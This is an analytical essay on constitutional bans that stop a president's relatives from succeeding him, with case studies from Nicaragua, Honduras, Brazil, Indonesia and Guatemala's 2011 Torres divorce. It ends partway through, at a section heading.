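# Constitutional bans on relatives and allies succeeding an incumbent, and how they are evaded

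## What the bans are and why constitutions have them

Many constitutions limit how long one person can be president, but a term limit alone leaves the president's spouse, children, siblings and political allies free to run. A president who can't run again can put forward a wife or brother, use government money and staff to support the campaign, and keep giving orders after leaving office. A successor through whom the previous officeholder keeps control is a proxy successor.

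Some constitutions, many of them in Latin America, address part of this problem with a relative ban, a rule that makes specified relatives of an incumbent ineligible for the incumbent's office. The incumbent here is whoever holds the office when the election for the next term takes place. Such rules extend the term limit from the incumbent to the incumbent's family, and ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, describes them as a "lateral manifestation" of the ban on re-election.

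Election officials cannot tell from a candidate's marriage or friendships who will really govern, so the rule has to be a blunt one based on records they can check, such as birth certificates.

### Counting the degrees

A drafter has to decide which relatives a ban covers, and most texts do this by degree of consanguinity, or distance by blood. The degree between a president and a relative is the number of steps from the president up to the nearest ancestor the two share and back down to the relative.

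```
                               Grandmother
                              /           \
   Wife's mother          Mother           Aunt
    /        \            /     \             \
 Wife's     Wife === PRESIDENT  Sister     First cousin
 brother                          |
                                Nephew
```

The president's sister is two degrees away, one step up to their mother and one step down. Her son, the president's nephew, is three degrees away. A first cousin is four degrees away: mother, grandmother, aunt, cousin. A ban "to the fourth degree" therefore covers first cousins and all closer relatives, but not a first cousin's children, who are five degrees away. In a direct line, each generation counts as one degree, so a child is one degree away and a grandchild two.

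The number of relatives barred depends heavily on the degree of kinship the ban covers. In a family where every couple has three children, a president has two siblings, six nephews and nieces, four aunts and uncles and twelve first cousins. Of these twenty-four relatives, a ban to the second degree covers only the siblings, while a ban to the fourth degree covers all of them.

The degree of affinity measures distance by marriage, and the marriage itself adds no step. The wife's brother is two steps from her, so he is the president's brother-in-law in the second degree. The husband of the president's sister is also in the second degree, because she is two steps from the president. The wife's nephew is in the third degree, so a ban that stops at the second does not cover him.

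A spouse has no degree of kinship, because affinity is counted from the marriage and the marriage itself is not a step in the count. Some drafters therefore name the spouse separately, while others leave judges to decide whether "relatives" includes spouses. That question came up in Guatemala in 2011, when Sandra Torres divorced President Álvaro Colom in order to run for his office and the courts still kept her off the ballot.

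### Two purposes

Guatemala's Constitutional Court gave two reasons for the country's ban in an August 2011 judgment in the Torres litigation. The ban is meant to prevent the "dynastic or nepotism-based transmission of power", and to stop a candidate from running "under conditions of superiority compared to other candidates", which would breach the principle of equality. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR), which examines complaints against states in the Americas, quoted both reasons in a 2020 report.

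The court grouped these concerns together, and they usually do coincide, as when a president's son runs with the ministries' help and keeps the family in power. But they address different harms. If a president's daughter wins a fair contest without any state help, the same family still governs for another term, which troubles people worried about dynasties but not those worried about fair competition. If the president's chosen heir is instead an unrelated finance minister who tours the country opening new roads before audiences of public employees, there is no dynasty, but the contest is as unfair as it would be if the heir were a son.

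The IACHR has applied the fairness reason to a dispute that did not involve relatives. Its report on Nicaragua's election of November 2011 responded to a complaint from the candidate who finished second to the sitting president, Daniel Ortega. The Commission drew on the reasoning in the Guatemalan judgment because it had to decide whether a rival had been able to compete on equal terms. It held that for an election to be authentic, a state must refrain from "favoring any candidate or political group", which covers a cousin, a vice-president and the incumbent alike.

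The same report reproduces the findings of European Union observers, who saw Ortega's party use public buildings and state vehicles in that campaign. Public employees had to attend events, as did schoolchildren during class hours, and the government turned openings of public works into party events. In almost all the media that the observers monitored, the party had more campaign airtime than all its rivals combined. The candidate was the president himself, so this is evidence about what an incumbent's office can supply, not about relatives. But a president can use all these advantages to help another candidate, whether or not that candidate is a relative.

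A ban on relatives is an imprecise way to keep elections fair. It excludes an estranged brother who leads the opposition and whom the president would never help, while allowing a favoured minister to run. Drafters have often added other disqualifications for this reason. Nicaragua's *Constitución Política* (Asamblea Nacional Constituyente, 1939) barred the president's relatives. The same article barred ministers and senior judges who had served at any time in the year before the election, and soldiers on active duty in the last year of the presidential term. These additional clauses are based on the candidate's own access to state power, so they do not cover a friend of the president who has never held a post.

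The two purposes also require different covered periods, meaning the time during which being related to the officeholder triggers the ban. If the aim is to prevent unfair help from the government, the period can end soon after the president leaves, because the help ends too. A short period is weak protection against dynasty, since the family can sit out one term and return. The purpose also matters in court. Under the American Convention on Human Rights, as the IACHR reads it, a restriction on standing for office must have a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate to it, so a government defending its ban must be able to identify the harm it prevents.

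### Nicaragua and the Somozas

Central America's bans developed in a region that had made rotation in office a condition of peace. According to *La reelección presidencial en Centroamérica* (Orozco, Carrión and colleagues, 2018), the five Central American states signed a convention on 20 December 1907 promising to prohibit presidential re-election wherever their constitutions still allowed it, and to adopt every provision needed to guarantee alternation in power. The convention did not single out relatives, but banning them from succeeding an incumbent is an obvious way to carry out that promise, and Nicaragua had such a ban within four years.

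An assembly approved that constitution in November 1911, and the text circulates as *Cost. Nicaragua 1912 spagnolo* (1912). Article 104 barred anyone who had exercised the presidency from serving the next term. Article 105 barred the president's relatives by blood or marriage, without limit in the direct line and to the fourth degree among collateral relatives. It also barred the relatives of anyone who had exercised the presidency in the six months before the election, so a president could not free his family to run by resigning at the last minute.

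Anastasio Somoza García, the head of the National Guard, fell under this article because his wife was a niece of President Juan Bautista Sacasa, which made Somoza a relative by marriage in the third degree. On 31 May 1936 his forces attacked Managua, and on 6 June Sacasa resigned and sailed into exile. Somoza won the presidential election that December, almost exactly six months after the resignation. Whether or not he planned the timing, a ban on the incumbent's relatives is of little use when one of them can force the incumbent out.

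Somoza García then ruled for twenty years, "directly as president or indirectly through carefully chosen puppet presidents", according to Country Studies' *The Somoza Era, 1936-74*, a history from the US Library of Congress. The bans stayed in the constitution for nearly all of that time. The 1939 constitution prohibited immediate re-election and kept the bar on relatives to the fourth degree, but the assembly that wrote it also gave Somoza García a further eight-year term, so neither rule blocked him until 1947.

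That year Somoza García turned to an ally, the elderly Leonardo Argüello, and used the National Guard and government resources to get him elected. This is substitution, the incumbent's switch from a barred successor to one the rule does not cover. But Argüello had no intention of being a puppet. Within a month of taking office he had begun to challenge Somoza García's power, and the Guard overthrew him. A family associate filled in, and then a new constituent assembly appointed Somoza García's uncle, Víctor Román Reyes. The episode suggests that a ruler might prefer a relative because an ally may be less loyal, so a ban can weaken him even when he evades it. It also shows that this harm is limited when the ruler commands the army and can remove a disloyal successor.

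The constitution that came out of this assembly again barred relatives, but it narrowed the ban on relatives by marriage to the second degree. The next constitution, of 1950, returned to the fourth degree for relatives by both blood and marriage. The people its article 186 barred from election as president included the outgoing president, anyone who had filled in during the last six months of the term, and the president's relatives (*Cost. Nicaragua 1950 spagnolo*, 1950).

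Somoza García, who had returned to office after an election in 1950, wanted another term. The Congreso Nacional de Nicaragua's *Refórmase Parcialmente la Constitución de la República* (1955), which Congress passed in August 1954 and he signed in April 1955, allowed this by replacing article 186 with a shorter list of disqualifications. The new list dropped the bans on re-election, stand-in presidents and the president's relatives, so the president's son could now become president. It still disqualified coup leaders and their relatives to the fourth degree, which includes first cousins.

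The son needed the change sooner than expected. On 21 September 1956 a young poet, Rigoberto López Pérez, shot Somoza García at a party celebrating his nomination for the new term. Somoza García died eight days later. His eldest son, Luis Somoza Debayle, was by then president of Congress, and he took over in two steps.

The vacancy had to be filled first, and articles 188 and 189 of the 1950 constitution set out how. If the president was absent, a designate he had endorsed would step in. Failing that, the president of Congress would take over and have Congress choose a successor from among its members. These rules had never excluded relatives. The ban in article 186 applied only to people *elected* president by popular vote, so even the full 1950 text would have allowed Luis Somoza to become interim president.

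He won the February 1957 election with little opposition after the Conservative Party refused to take part. The 1955 amendment did matter here, because the old article 186 would have made him ineligible for serving as stand-in president during the last six months of the term. It is less clear whether he would also have been ineligible as the president's son, since the 1950 wording covered relatives "of the President of the Republic" and his father had been dead for four months on election day. The 1912 and 1939 wording would clearly have barred him, because it also covered the six months before the election.

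Once in office, Luis Somoza restored the bans through the Congreso Nacional de Nicaragua's *Decreto Legislativo 438, Reformando la Constitución* (1959), which repealed the 1955 change and brought back the old list, including the bars on re-election and on relatives to the fourth degree. Country Studies treats his restoration of the re-election ban as part of an effort to open up the government. As a result, neither he nor his younger brother Anastasio could lawfully take the presidency in 1963. It went to René Schick, a trusted friend of the family who had signed the decree as minister of education, while Anastasio kept command of the National Guard. Schick died in 1966 and another friend, Lorenzo Guerrero, finished the term. Because the incumbent was no longer a Somoza, the ban on relatives did not apply to Anastasio in the election of February 1967, which he won.

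The restored ban worked as written, but it only meant that friends held the presidency for one term between two brothers. A dictatorship is a hard test for any constitutional rule, so Nicaragua's experience does not show that such bans are useless where courts and elections are free. The Nicaraguan texts do show where the gaps were. The constitution of 1974 closed one of them, eighteen years after Luis Somoza had used it, by requiring Congress to fill a vacancy in the presidency with a member who was not related to the president within the fourth degree.

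### Where bans on a president's relatives stand today

Nicaragua wrote a new and more elaborate ban in 1995, but a 2025 amendment created a co-presidency for Daniel Ortega and his wife, Rosario Murillo. Elsewhere in Central America, bans usually cover relatives to the fourth degree by blood and the second by marriage. Costa Rica's constitution lists relationships instead of degrees. Brazil's ban stops at the second degree but also covers the relatives of governors and mayors. Brazilian lawyers call its effect reflex ineligibility (*inelegibilidade reflexa*) because one person's office makes another person ineligible.

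In November 2024, voters in Gabon approved a new constitution that bans family succession. Omar Bongo had governed the country from 1967 until his death in 2009, and his son Ali then held the presidency until soldiers deposed him in 2023. Legislatures sometimes amend these clauses, as El Salvador's did in July 2025 when it allowed indefinite re-election, so anyone relying on one needs the wording currently in force.

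| Country | Provision | Who cannot stand for president |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Art. 186(c) | Relatives to the fourth degree by blood, second by marriage |
| Honduras | Art. 240 | Relatives to the fourth degree by blood, second by marriage |
| Costa Rica | Art. 132(3) | Ancestors, descendants and siblings, by blood or marriage |
| Panama | Art. 192 | Relatives to the fourth degree by blood, second by marriage |
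| El Salvador | Art. 152 (wording before July 2025) | Spouse, and relatives to the fourth degree by blood, second by marriage |
| Paraguay | Art. 235 | Spouse, and relatives to the fourth degree by blood, second by marriage |
| Brazil | Art. 14, § 7 | Spouse, and relatives to the second degree by blood, marriage or adoption, except those already in elected office and seeking re-election |
| Gabon | Constitution of 2024 | Members of the president's family, as successors to the president |

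## Deciding who is barred, and justifying it

Drafters of a ban on relatives must decide how distant a relative it covers, whether it names spouses and partners, which offices it applies to, in what territory, and for how long. A broader ban leaves the incumbent fewer relatives to hand power to, but it also excludes more people who would never have governed on his behalf, and any of them can challenge it in court.

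### How distant a relative

Election officials can quickly apply a short list of close relatives, such as Costa Rica's. Two birth certificates naming the same mother show that a candidate is the president's sister. Proving that a candidate is the president's first cousin takes four certificates (the candidate's, the president's and one for a parent of each), because only the parents' certificates name the shared grandparent. Where civil registers have gaps, a ban to the fourth degree, which covers first cousins, will cause more disputes and mistakes.

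A narrow list leaves nephews, nieces and cousins free to run. How much this matters depends on the family, because degrees of kinship measure ancestry, and a president may trust a cousin he grew up with more than a half-brother he met at thirty. In *Derecho electoral*, a survey of voting and candidacy rules across Latin America, Aragón (2007) accepted that a ban may make sense for a president's very close relatives, but he thought extending it to the fourth degree, as Ecuador then did, was excessive and hard to reconcile with equality.

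Central American bans usually cover relatives by marriage only to the second degree, perhaps because a wider limit would bar many people, such as a cousin's husband, whom few voters would consider part of the ruling family. If everyone marries in the family used earlier, in which every couple has three children, a second-degree limit covers four siblings-in-law of the president: the wife's two siblings and the spouses of the president's own two. A fourth-degree limit raises the total to forty-eight by adding the wife's nephews, nieces, aunts, uncles and cousins, and the spouses of the president's own.

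But the shorter limit leaves out some relatives. Nicaragua's old clause covered Somoza García, the husband of President Sacasa's niece, only because it went beyond the second degree. The clauses now in force in Guatemala, Honduras and Brazil would not have covered him.

### Spouses and partners

The bans in Honduras, El Salvador, Paraguay and Brazil name the spouse, so they apply whether or not a spouse counts as a relative. Guatemala's article 186 mentions only relatives, which allowed Sandra Torres's side to argue in 2011 that a wife is not one.

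Unmarried partners are harder to define in law, because there may be no certificate to check. A couple can avoid a clause that covers only spouses by never marrying, but if the clause covers anyone who lives with the president as a partner, officials and judges have to decide how much time and money two people must share to count as a couple. Rivals will also have a reason to collect evidence about a candidate's private life. Drafters therefore have to choose between a fixed rule, which depends on a plain fact such as a date or a family relationship, and an open standard, which requires a judge to weigh purpose or intent.

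Brazilian courts extended the ban to unmarried partners without any change to the constitution's text. In 2004 the Superior Electoral Court barred a woman from running to succeed her partner, the female mayor of Viseu, in the state of Pará. The constitution mentioned only spouses and relatives, and Brazil did not yet recognise same-sex marriage, but the judges reasoned that a stable relationship creates the same political interest as a marriage. Drafters who don't want to depend on judges for this can include partners in the ban and define them by recorded facts, such as a registered union or a child in common, though couples with neither will escape it.

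### Which offices, and whose relatives

The narrowest clauses bar the president's relatives from becoming president or vice-president but let them sit in the legislature. Aragón found such clauses in Bolivia, Ecuador, Nicaragua and Paraguay. Including the vice-presidency makes sense, since a brother elected vice-president takes over if the president dies or resigns.

Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala also barred the president's relatives from the legislature. Luis Somoza's career is an argument for such a ban, because he was president of Congress when his father was shot and became president under the vacancy rules. In Honduras, the president of Congress is still next in line after the vice-president. Article 250 of the Honduran constitution also bars a president's relatives from serving as ministers, and it covers the same degrees of kinship as the ban on the presidency.

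Each office added to the ban increases the burden on the person excluded. A president's sister who can't run for president may still become a senator or a mayor. If the ban covers those offices too, she can't have an elected career while her brother governs, and a court will want a stronger justification for that than for keeping her out of one election.

Some countries have also extended the ban to relatives of officials below the president. Colombia had the broadest ban in Aragón's survey, disqualifying relatives of any official who exercises public authority. Honduras barred relatives of senior civil and military officials from serving in Congress. Aragón objected to this extension more than to any other part of the kinship rules. The number of people affected grows with the number of officials, and a middle-ranking official can do much less for a candidate than a president can.

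The more officials a ban covers, the more precisely it must specify which posts are closed to their relatives. In the Honduran town of Talanga, the councillor Marvin Aguilar applied to stand as an independent but risked disqualification because his sister-in-law sat on the national electoral council. He told the broadcaster Radio América that article 199 of the constitution, which restricts the relatives of officials, did not apply to municipal posts because article 296 governs those. A list of the barred offices in the clause itself would have settled the question before he applied.

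### Over what territory

Extending a ban to governors and mayors raises the question of where it applies, since they, unlike a president, govern only part of the country. Brazil makes relatives ineligible within the territory the officeholder governs. A mayor's wife cannot run for mayor or council in that town, but she can in the next one. A governor's wife cannot run for any office in the state, and a president's wife cannot run for any office in Brazil.

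Without an exemption, the ban would end the careers of some politicians it was not meant to target. A senator whose brother won the presidency, for example, would have to leave the Senate when her term ended. The clause therefore exempts relatives who already hold elected office and are seeking re-election to it.

The territorial limit fits the aim of fairness well, because a mayor has no staff or vehicles to lend in a town that somebody else runs. It does less to prevent dynasties, because a family that controls one town can put forward its next member in a neighbouring one, and then in another, without breaking the rule. Barring a mayor's relatives from running for mayor anywhere in the country would stop that, but it would also exclude relatives in distant towns where the mayor could not help them.

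### One family under three texts

A hypothetical president is finishing his term. He is separated but not divorced from his wife, and he lives with a partner. He also has a brother, a first cousin and a son-in-law. All five want to run for president in the coming election.

| Can this person run? | Guatemala | Honduras | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | No, on the courts' reading of "relatives" | No, the text names the spouse | No, the text names the spouse |
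| Partner | Unclear, the text does not mention partners | Unclear, the text does not mention partners | No, courts treat a stable union like a marriage |
| Brother | No, second degree by blood | No, second degree by blood | No, second degree by blood |
| First cousin | No, fourth degree by blood | No, fourth degree by blood | Yes, the ban stops at the second degree |
| Son-in-law | No, first degree by marriage | No, first degree by marriage | No, first degree by marriage |

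Brazil's exemption for re-election doesn't cover the brother, even if he is a senator, because he would be seeking a new office.

All three constitutions bar the president's wife, brother and son-in-law, but they differ on unmarried partners and cousins. In Guatemala and Honduras, a woman who lives with the president may be able to run, while a cousin he has never met cannot. Brazil allows the cousin to run and, following a court ruling, bars the partner. Its approach seems closer to the real danger, because a family tree is a poor guide to how much either person matters to the president.

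The same five people are all eligible under all three texts if they wait until the president has been out of office for a full term.

### Xiomara Castro and the one-year limit

On 28 June 2009, soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras, seven months before his term ended. His wife, Xiomara Castro, ran for president in November 2013 and lost, then won in November 2021.

Article 240 of the Honduran constitution bars the spouse and other close relatives of anyone who was president, or stood in as president, in the year before the election. Porfirio Lobo was president in the year before the 2013 election, and Juan Orlando Hernández was president in the year before the 2021 election. Castro was married to neither, so the article did not apply to her. It would have applied in November 2009, because her husband had been president only five months earlier.

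The article worked as written. Its short reach is a defect if the purpose is to prevent dynasties, but not if it is to keep elections fair. Castro had no unfair help from the government in either campaign, since the rival National Party controlled it both times. The short reach was especially hard to square with preventing dynasties in 2013, when article 239 of the constitution still barred former presidents from ever holding the office again. Zelaya was therefore ineligible for life, but the rule meant to stop him from returning through his wife had lapsed after a year. By 2021 the lifetime ban no longer stood in his way, because the Supreme Court had declared article 239 inapplicable in 2015, which opened the way to re-election.

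A longer covered period would have helped only up to a point. A bar lasting one full term might have delayed Castro's first campaign. To stop her in 2021, the bar would have had to last more than twelve years after soldiers flew her husband out of the country, and it would have excluded her for being married to someone that long out of office. Matching her husband's own ban would have meant excluding her for life.

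Linking the ban to the incumbent also allows relatives to win office on the same day. After the 2021 election, a former Honduran electoral official told Radio América that Castro's victory did not disqualify her daughter or brother-in-law, because Castro had not yet taken office. The official took a different view of Erasmo Portillo, a National Party candidate whose father-in-law was serving as one of the outgoing president's deputies.

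Once Castro was president, the article did apply to her family. Mario Portillo, a congressman from her party, told Radio América that Zelaya and the rest of the family could not run in the 2025 elections because of their ties to her. Rixi Moncada, a minister, won the party's primary with 92.63 per cent of the vote. Ana García, the wife of former president Hernández, ran in the National Party's primary, according to Radio América. The one-year limit did not bar her because Hernández had left office in January 2022, but she lost to Nasry Asfura, who won 75.84 per cent of the vote.

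### The right to stand for office

A person barred from running can argue that the ban violates the right to stand for election, which human rights treaties protect but allow states to limit. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, studied one such limit, the term limit, at the request of the Organization of American States. It wrote in its *Report on Term-Limits* (2018) that a restriction on standing for office must have a legitimate aim, be necessary in a democratic society, and be reasonable. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR) later quoted this test in its report on Nicaragua's 2011 election.

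In the Americas, bans on relatives face an obstacle before the test is applied, because Article 23(2) of the American Convention on Human Rights allows the law to regulate political rights "only" on listed grounds. These are age, nationality, residence, language, education, civil and mental capacity, and criminal conviction, but not kinship. In 2017 Bolivia's constitutional court treated the list as complete and set aside the country's limit on re-election. On that reading, every ban on relatives in the region would breach the Convention.

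The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected that reading in 2021, in Advisory Opinion OC-28/21. Colombia had asked whether states may forbid indefinite presidential re-election. The judges separated penalties imposed on a particular person from general rules about who can stand. A penalty that removes someone's political rights requires a criminal conviction. For general rules the list cannot be complete, because no state could run an election using only those grounds. A restriction that is missing from the list can therefore be lawful, provided that it meets five conditions:

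- **Legality:** a law sets out the restriction clearly, including the circumstances in which it applies.
- **Legitimate purpose:** the restriction serves an aim that the Convention accepts.
- **Suitability:** it is capable of achieving that aim.
- **Necessity:** no alternative would achieve the aim equally well while doing less harm to the right.
- **Proportionality:** the loss to the person is not out of scale with the public benefit.

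The judges found that a ban on indefinite re-election has a legitimate purpose, since it stops one person from holding on to power and protects pluralism and the separation of powers. They considered the ban suitable because presidential systems concentrate so much power in one office, and necessary because they could identify no other measure that would work as well.

OC-28/21 was about presidents, not their families, so its application to relatives is open to argument. A clause that specifies the barred degrees of kinship should easily meet the legality requirement. The ban's purpose is also easy to justify where the worry is a proxy successor, because a president who governs through his wife is still holding on to power. It is harder to justify where the relative would govern independently. The Convention allows measures that keep one person from staying in power, but it is not clear that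 it allows barring people because of their family ties.

Suitability and necessity are harder to show. The ban only partly achieves its aim because of substitution. Milder measures also exist, such as rules against using public money and staff in campaigns, and a government defending its ban would have to show that these don't work well enough. Its best evidence would be the record of past elections. The abuses that European Union observers recorded in Nicaragua in 2011 suggest that such rules achieve little when the incumbent's own appointees enforce them.

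Whether a ban is proportionate depends on which relatives it covers, which offices it closes to them and how long it lasts. A ban that bars a president's wife, children and siblings from one office for one term is much easier to defend than one that keeps cousins out of every elected post.

Two of the Venice Commission's arguments for term limits do not apply to relatives. The first is that someone seeking re-election has already exercised the right to be elected, but an outgoing president's sister has not. The second is that treaties do not list having served the permitted number of terms as a prohibited ground of discrimination, but Article 1(1) of the American Convention, which the Commission quoted, prohibits discrimination on grounds of birth or "any other social condition". A ban on relatives therefore needs a stronger justification than the term limit it protects, and a government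 cannot provide one simply by citing OC-28/21.

### Indonesia's court strikes down a ban

One national court, Indonesia's, has ruled directly on these questions, and it decided against the ban. By 2013, at least twenty-three political dynasties held provincial and district offices in the country (Hendrianto and Siregar 2016, *Developments in Indonesian Constitutional Law*). In March 2015, a new law on regional elections required that candidates "have no conflict of interest with the incumbent". The law's official explanatory notes defined such a conflict as a tie of blood or marriage to the sitting governor, district head or mayor, or to their deputies. Relatives could run once a full term had passed.

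Adnan Purichta Ichsan brought the challenge while considering a run for head of Gowa district in South Sulawesi that December. His father held the post, his grandfather had held it before, and his uncle was governor of the province, so he closely fit the law's description of a barred candidate. Five other petitioners filed similar cases.

On 8 July 2015 the court ruled in his favour. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Prohibiting Incumbent's Relatives Candidacy, Act of Regional Elections Violates the Constitution* (2015), the judges accepted that lawmakers wanted fair competition and fewer dynasties. But they found that the rule treated people differently "solely based on someone's birth and blood ties", although the constitution guarantees freedom from discrimination on any basis.

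They also found the phrase about conflicts of interest too vague, because a citizen's right to stand could depend on which official interpreted it. The explanatory notes were more specific, but they added a rule that was not in the statute, which such notes cannot do.

The judges then argued that the law restricted the wrong person. A relative gains an advantage only if the incumbent provides it, directly or indirectly, so the law should control the incumbent.

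If the Indonesian statute itself had listed the relatives and the one-term gap, the objections about vagueness and the explanatory notes would have disappeared, but better drafting could not have answered the objection about discrimination. Because the ban was in an ordinary statute, the court could measure it against the constitution and strike it down. Most of the Latin American bans are in constitutions, which makes a similar ruling harder to reach, though not impossible, as the Bolivian and Honduran judgments on re-election show.

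*Indonesia at Melbourne*, a University of Melbourne blog, immediately published a critical reply arguing that the court had called for better control of incumbents while abolishing one of the controls. The article said the Ministry of Home Affairs had counted more than fifty areas where members of one family held leadership positions, and the anti-corruption commission had already arrested several governors and district heads from such families. It also accused the court of inconsistency, because the court had accepted that election commission members must have been out of party politics for five years, and its own judges were subject to a seven-year rule.

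The point about control is a good one, because hidden help from a father to a son is difficult to prove, and by the time anyone proves it the son may be in office. The charge of inconsistency is weaker, because people choose to join a party and can leave it, but Adnan could not change who his father was. In the same judgment, the court ruled that legislators must give up their seats once they become confirmed candidates for regional office, so it was willing to accept a restriction that candidates can remove by resigning.

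Adnan ran in Gowa and won.

### Objections to excluding relatives

Many people, like the Indonesian judges, object that these bans punish a person for birth or marriage. Aragón's classification of electoral rules helps explain why this objection is strong. Most disqualifications depend on a post that the candidate can resign from, but nobody can resign from kinship, which Aragón thought belonged with conditions such as age and nationality. A wife barred in Guatemala can also cite Article 4 of the country's constitution, which promises men and women equal opportunities whatever their civil status.

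The best reply is that the ban responds to a real difference between candidates, since one of them shares a home or a childhood with the person who controls the government. It does not punish that candidate or judge their character. The Corte de Constitucionalidad's *Constitución Política de la República de Guatemala* (2002), an edition of the constitution with extracts from the court's rulings, includes a 1992 judgment on article 4. The judges held that equality requires similar treatment for similar situations, but that lawmakers may distinguish between different situations if they have a reasonable justification. A president's wife or brother is plainly in a different situation from other candidates. That is much harder to say of a first cousin, so a wide ban is most likely to lose when it is applied to relatives that distant.

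Another complaint is that a clause naming spouses will mostly exclude women, because most presidents have been men. Some of those women had political careers of their own, and the rule disqualifies them because their husbands became president. In countries that have seldom or never elected a woman as president, a ban may exclude one of the few women with a real chance of winning.

Supporters can answer that the text applies equally to husbands, brothers and sons. In 2025, for example, Honduras's ban applied to the husband of a woman president. More importantly, a president can most easily keep governing through a spouse, so a ban that covered cousins but exempted wives would leave the most obvious route open. This justifies including spouses, but the effect will remain unequal for as long as most presidents are men. Keeping the covered period short reduces that inequality. Castro could run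 in 2013 and 2021 because Honduras's ban no longer applied to her, and she became the country's first woman president.

The remaining objection is that voters should decide. They can vote against the president's son if they dislike dynasties, and it is unclear why a court should know better if they elect him knowing whose son he is, as the voters of Gowa knew with Adnan.

Defenders of term limits have faced the same objection, that the limits restrict voters' rights. According to the Council of Europe's *Abolishing limits on presidential re-election is a step back in democratic development*, the Venice Commission concluded that they do not do so unduly. The people adopted the constitution, so its limits are their own decision about who can be on the ballot. The Venice Commission's *Report on Term-Limits* says that if they change their minds, they should amend the constitution under its own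 rules. The aim of keeping elections fair also answers the objection, because a vote shows what people want only if the contest was reasonably equal. A candidate with the government's staff and money behind him can win even if voters would have chosen someone else in a fair contest.

This reply is stronger for some bans than for others. Where voters approved the ban in a referendum, as in Gabon in 2024, it is fair to call it their decision. The reply is less convincing for a clause that an assembly wrote decades ago and that only a large majority of legislators can change, and weaker still for an ordinary statute like Indonesia's. The argument about fair contests applies whoever adopted the rule, but only while the president is in a position to help the candidate. Once he has left office and his opponents control the government, the only remaining reason to override the voters is dislike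 of dynasties, and voters who share that dislike can reject the candidate themselves.

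## Guatemala 2011: a divorce before the election and the courts' answer

Álvaro Colom was president of Guatemala from January 2008 to January 2012 and could not run for re-election. His wife, Sandra Torres, wanted to succeed him in the election of 11 September 2011, but the constitution bars a president's relatives from running. The couple divorced that spring, and electoral officials and then two courts had to decide whether an ex-wife could run.

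### A first lady with a minister's power

Torres coordinated the Social Cohesion Council, which managed the government's social programmes, and took part in cabinet meetings, according to the news agency IPS (*GUATEMALA*, 2011). The best-known programme, Mi Familia Progresa, gave cash to poor families and was modelled on Brazil's conditional transfers. Haering (2011), in *¿Un divorcio por el bien de la República?*, put its spending at about 500 million dollars in four years.

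She did all this without holding a government post. ASIES's *Informe analítico del proceso electoral Guatemala, 2011* (2012), an election report by a Guatemalan research institute, describes her as displacing the vice-president in some of his functions. She refused to account for her work, saying she was not a public official. Article 186 of the constitution also bars anyone who served as a minister in the six months before the election, but she had never been appointed to a post, so only the ban on relatives could apply to her.

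Haering, who taught at a Guatemalan university, thought it fairly clear that Torres had used the programme to build a network of dependent voters with taxpayers' money. His article is an opinion piece welcoming her exclusion, and he gives no figures for votes won this way. But the government had made the charge hard to check. Congresswoman Nineth Montenegro had asked the education minister, whose ministry managed the programme, for a full list of recipients, with their addresses, identity numbers and the amounts paid. The minister cited confidentiality and did not provide the list in the form she requested.

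Salguero Salvador (2025), in *A cuarenta años de la instauración de la Corte de Constitucionalidad*, recounts that in November 2009 the Constitutional Court ordered the minister to hand over the information within three days. He still did not comply, and in February 2010 the judges removed him from office. The dispute shows how strongly the government resisted outside scrutiny of a programme closely associated with the president's wife, but it does not prove that the money bought votes.

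Torres's side did not lead in ordinary campaign spending. ASIES estimated that before the official campaign opened on 2 May, her party, the National Unity of Hope (UNE), and its ally GANA had spent about 17.5 million quetzales, while the opposition Patriot Party of Otto Pérez Molina, a retired general, had spent about 21 million. If Torres had an unfair advantage, it came from her place in the government, and a cap on advertising would not have reduced it.

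### Is a wife a relative?

Article 186(c) bars "relatives within the fourth degree of consanguinity and second of affinity" of the president, but does not mention spouses. It also bars the relatives of coup leaders and of a vice-president acting as president. The ban on coup leaders' relatives later became important for Zury Ríos, a former dictator's daughter.

Before the divorce, Torres's supporters argued that she could run while still married, because the constitutional article bars relatives within certain degrees and a wife has no degree. Their premise about wives is correct, since under article 190 of the Civil Code, as printed in the Ministerio de Gobernación's *Codigo Civil Decreto Ley 106* (2018), spouses "are relatives, but do not form a degree".

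The constitution offers some support for this reading. Article 16, in the copy held by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, protects people from having to testify in criminal cases against their spouse, their legally recognised partner or their relatives "within the degrees of law". Because that article names spouses separately from relatives, a lawyer for Torres could argue that the drafters knew how to include spouses and chose not to in article 186.

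But the same article of the Civil Code also undermines the argument. It recognises kinship by blood up to the fourth degree and by marriage up to the second, and otherwise only the tie between an adopted child and the adopter. These are exactly the limits in article 186(c). The constitution's phrase therefore looks more like a description of everyone the law already treated as a relative by blood or marriage than a selection of some relatives. The code also expressly includes spouses among relatives.

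Article 192 of the code supports the same reading. It defines affinity as the bond that joins one spouse to the other and to the other's blood relatives, so a wife is related to her husband by affinity. Having no degree means that she is closer than the second degree, not outside it.

It would also be very odd for the ban to cover the president's brother-in-law and his wife's grandmother but not his wife. Nobody trying to prevent a family from keeping the presidency would write such a rule. The argument that spouses are exempt relies on a real gap in the wording, but it is weak.

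### The divorce

Torres announced on 8 March 2011 that she would run. Over the next three days, five public institutions were choosing the ten members of a new Constitutional Court, seven of whom would hear any case about her candidacy. Haering describes months of backroom deals over these appointments. He believes Torres turned to divorce as a last resort, when it became clear that the new court would not be friendly to her. The order of events fits his interpretation of her motives, since he dates her divorce petition to 3 a.m. on Friday 11 March, at the end of the selection.

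Blitz Quotidiano's *Guatemala, bloccata istanza divorzio moglie presidente*, an Italian report based on local media, gives 21 March as the filing date. Haering's date is more precise and he was writing in Guatemala, so 21 March may be when the news came out. Explaining her decision publicly, Torres said that she loved her husband but loved the people of Guatemala more, and had given him up for the good of the country.

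Opponents first tried to stop the divorce itself. A group of university students objected, and the family judge suspended the case to consider their objection. But a family court was a poor place to raise it, because the Civil Code lets a couple who have been married for more than a year divorce by agreement without giving a reason. They must settle who will look after any children, who will pay for them, and how a wife without enough income of her own will be supported. These rules do not require the couple to have stopped loving each other, or bar them from divorcing because one of them wants to be president.

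The judge granted the divorce in April. ASIES places it in March, but April is the more reliable date. According to The Tico Times' *Guatemala top court rejects Torres presidential run* (2011), the president of the Supreme Court gave that date when he explained that court's ruling.

The divorce gave Torres a second, better argument. Under article 198 of the Civil Code, kinship by marriage ends when the marriage is dissolved, so even if Torres was a relative while married, she stopped being one when she divorced.

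### From the registry to the Constitutional Court

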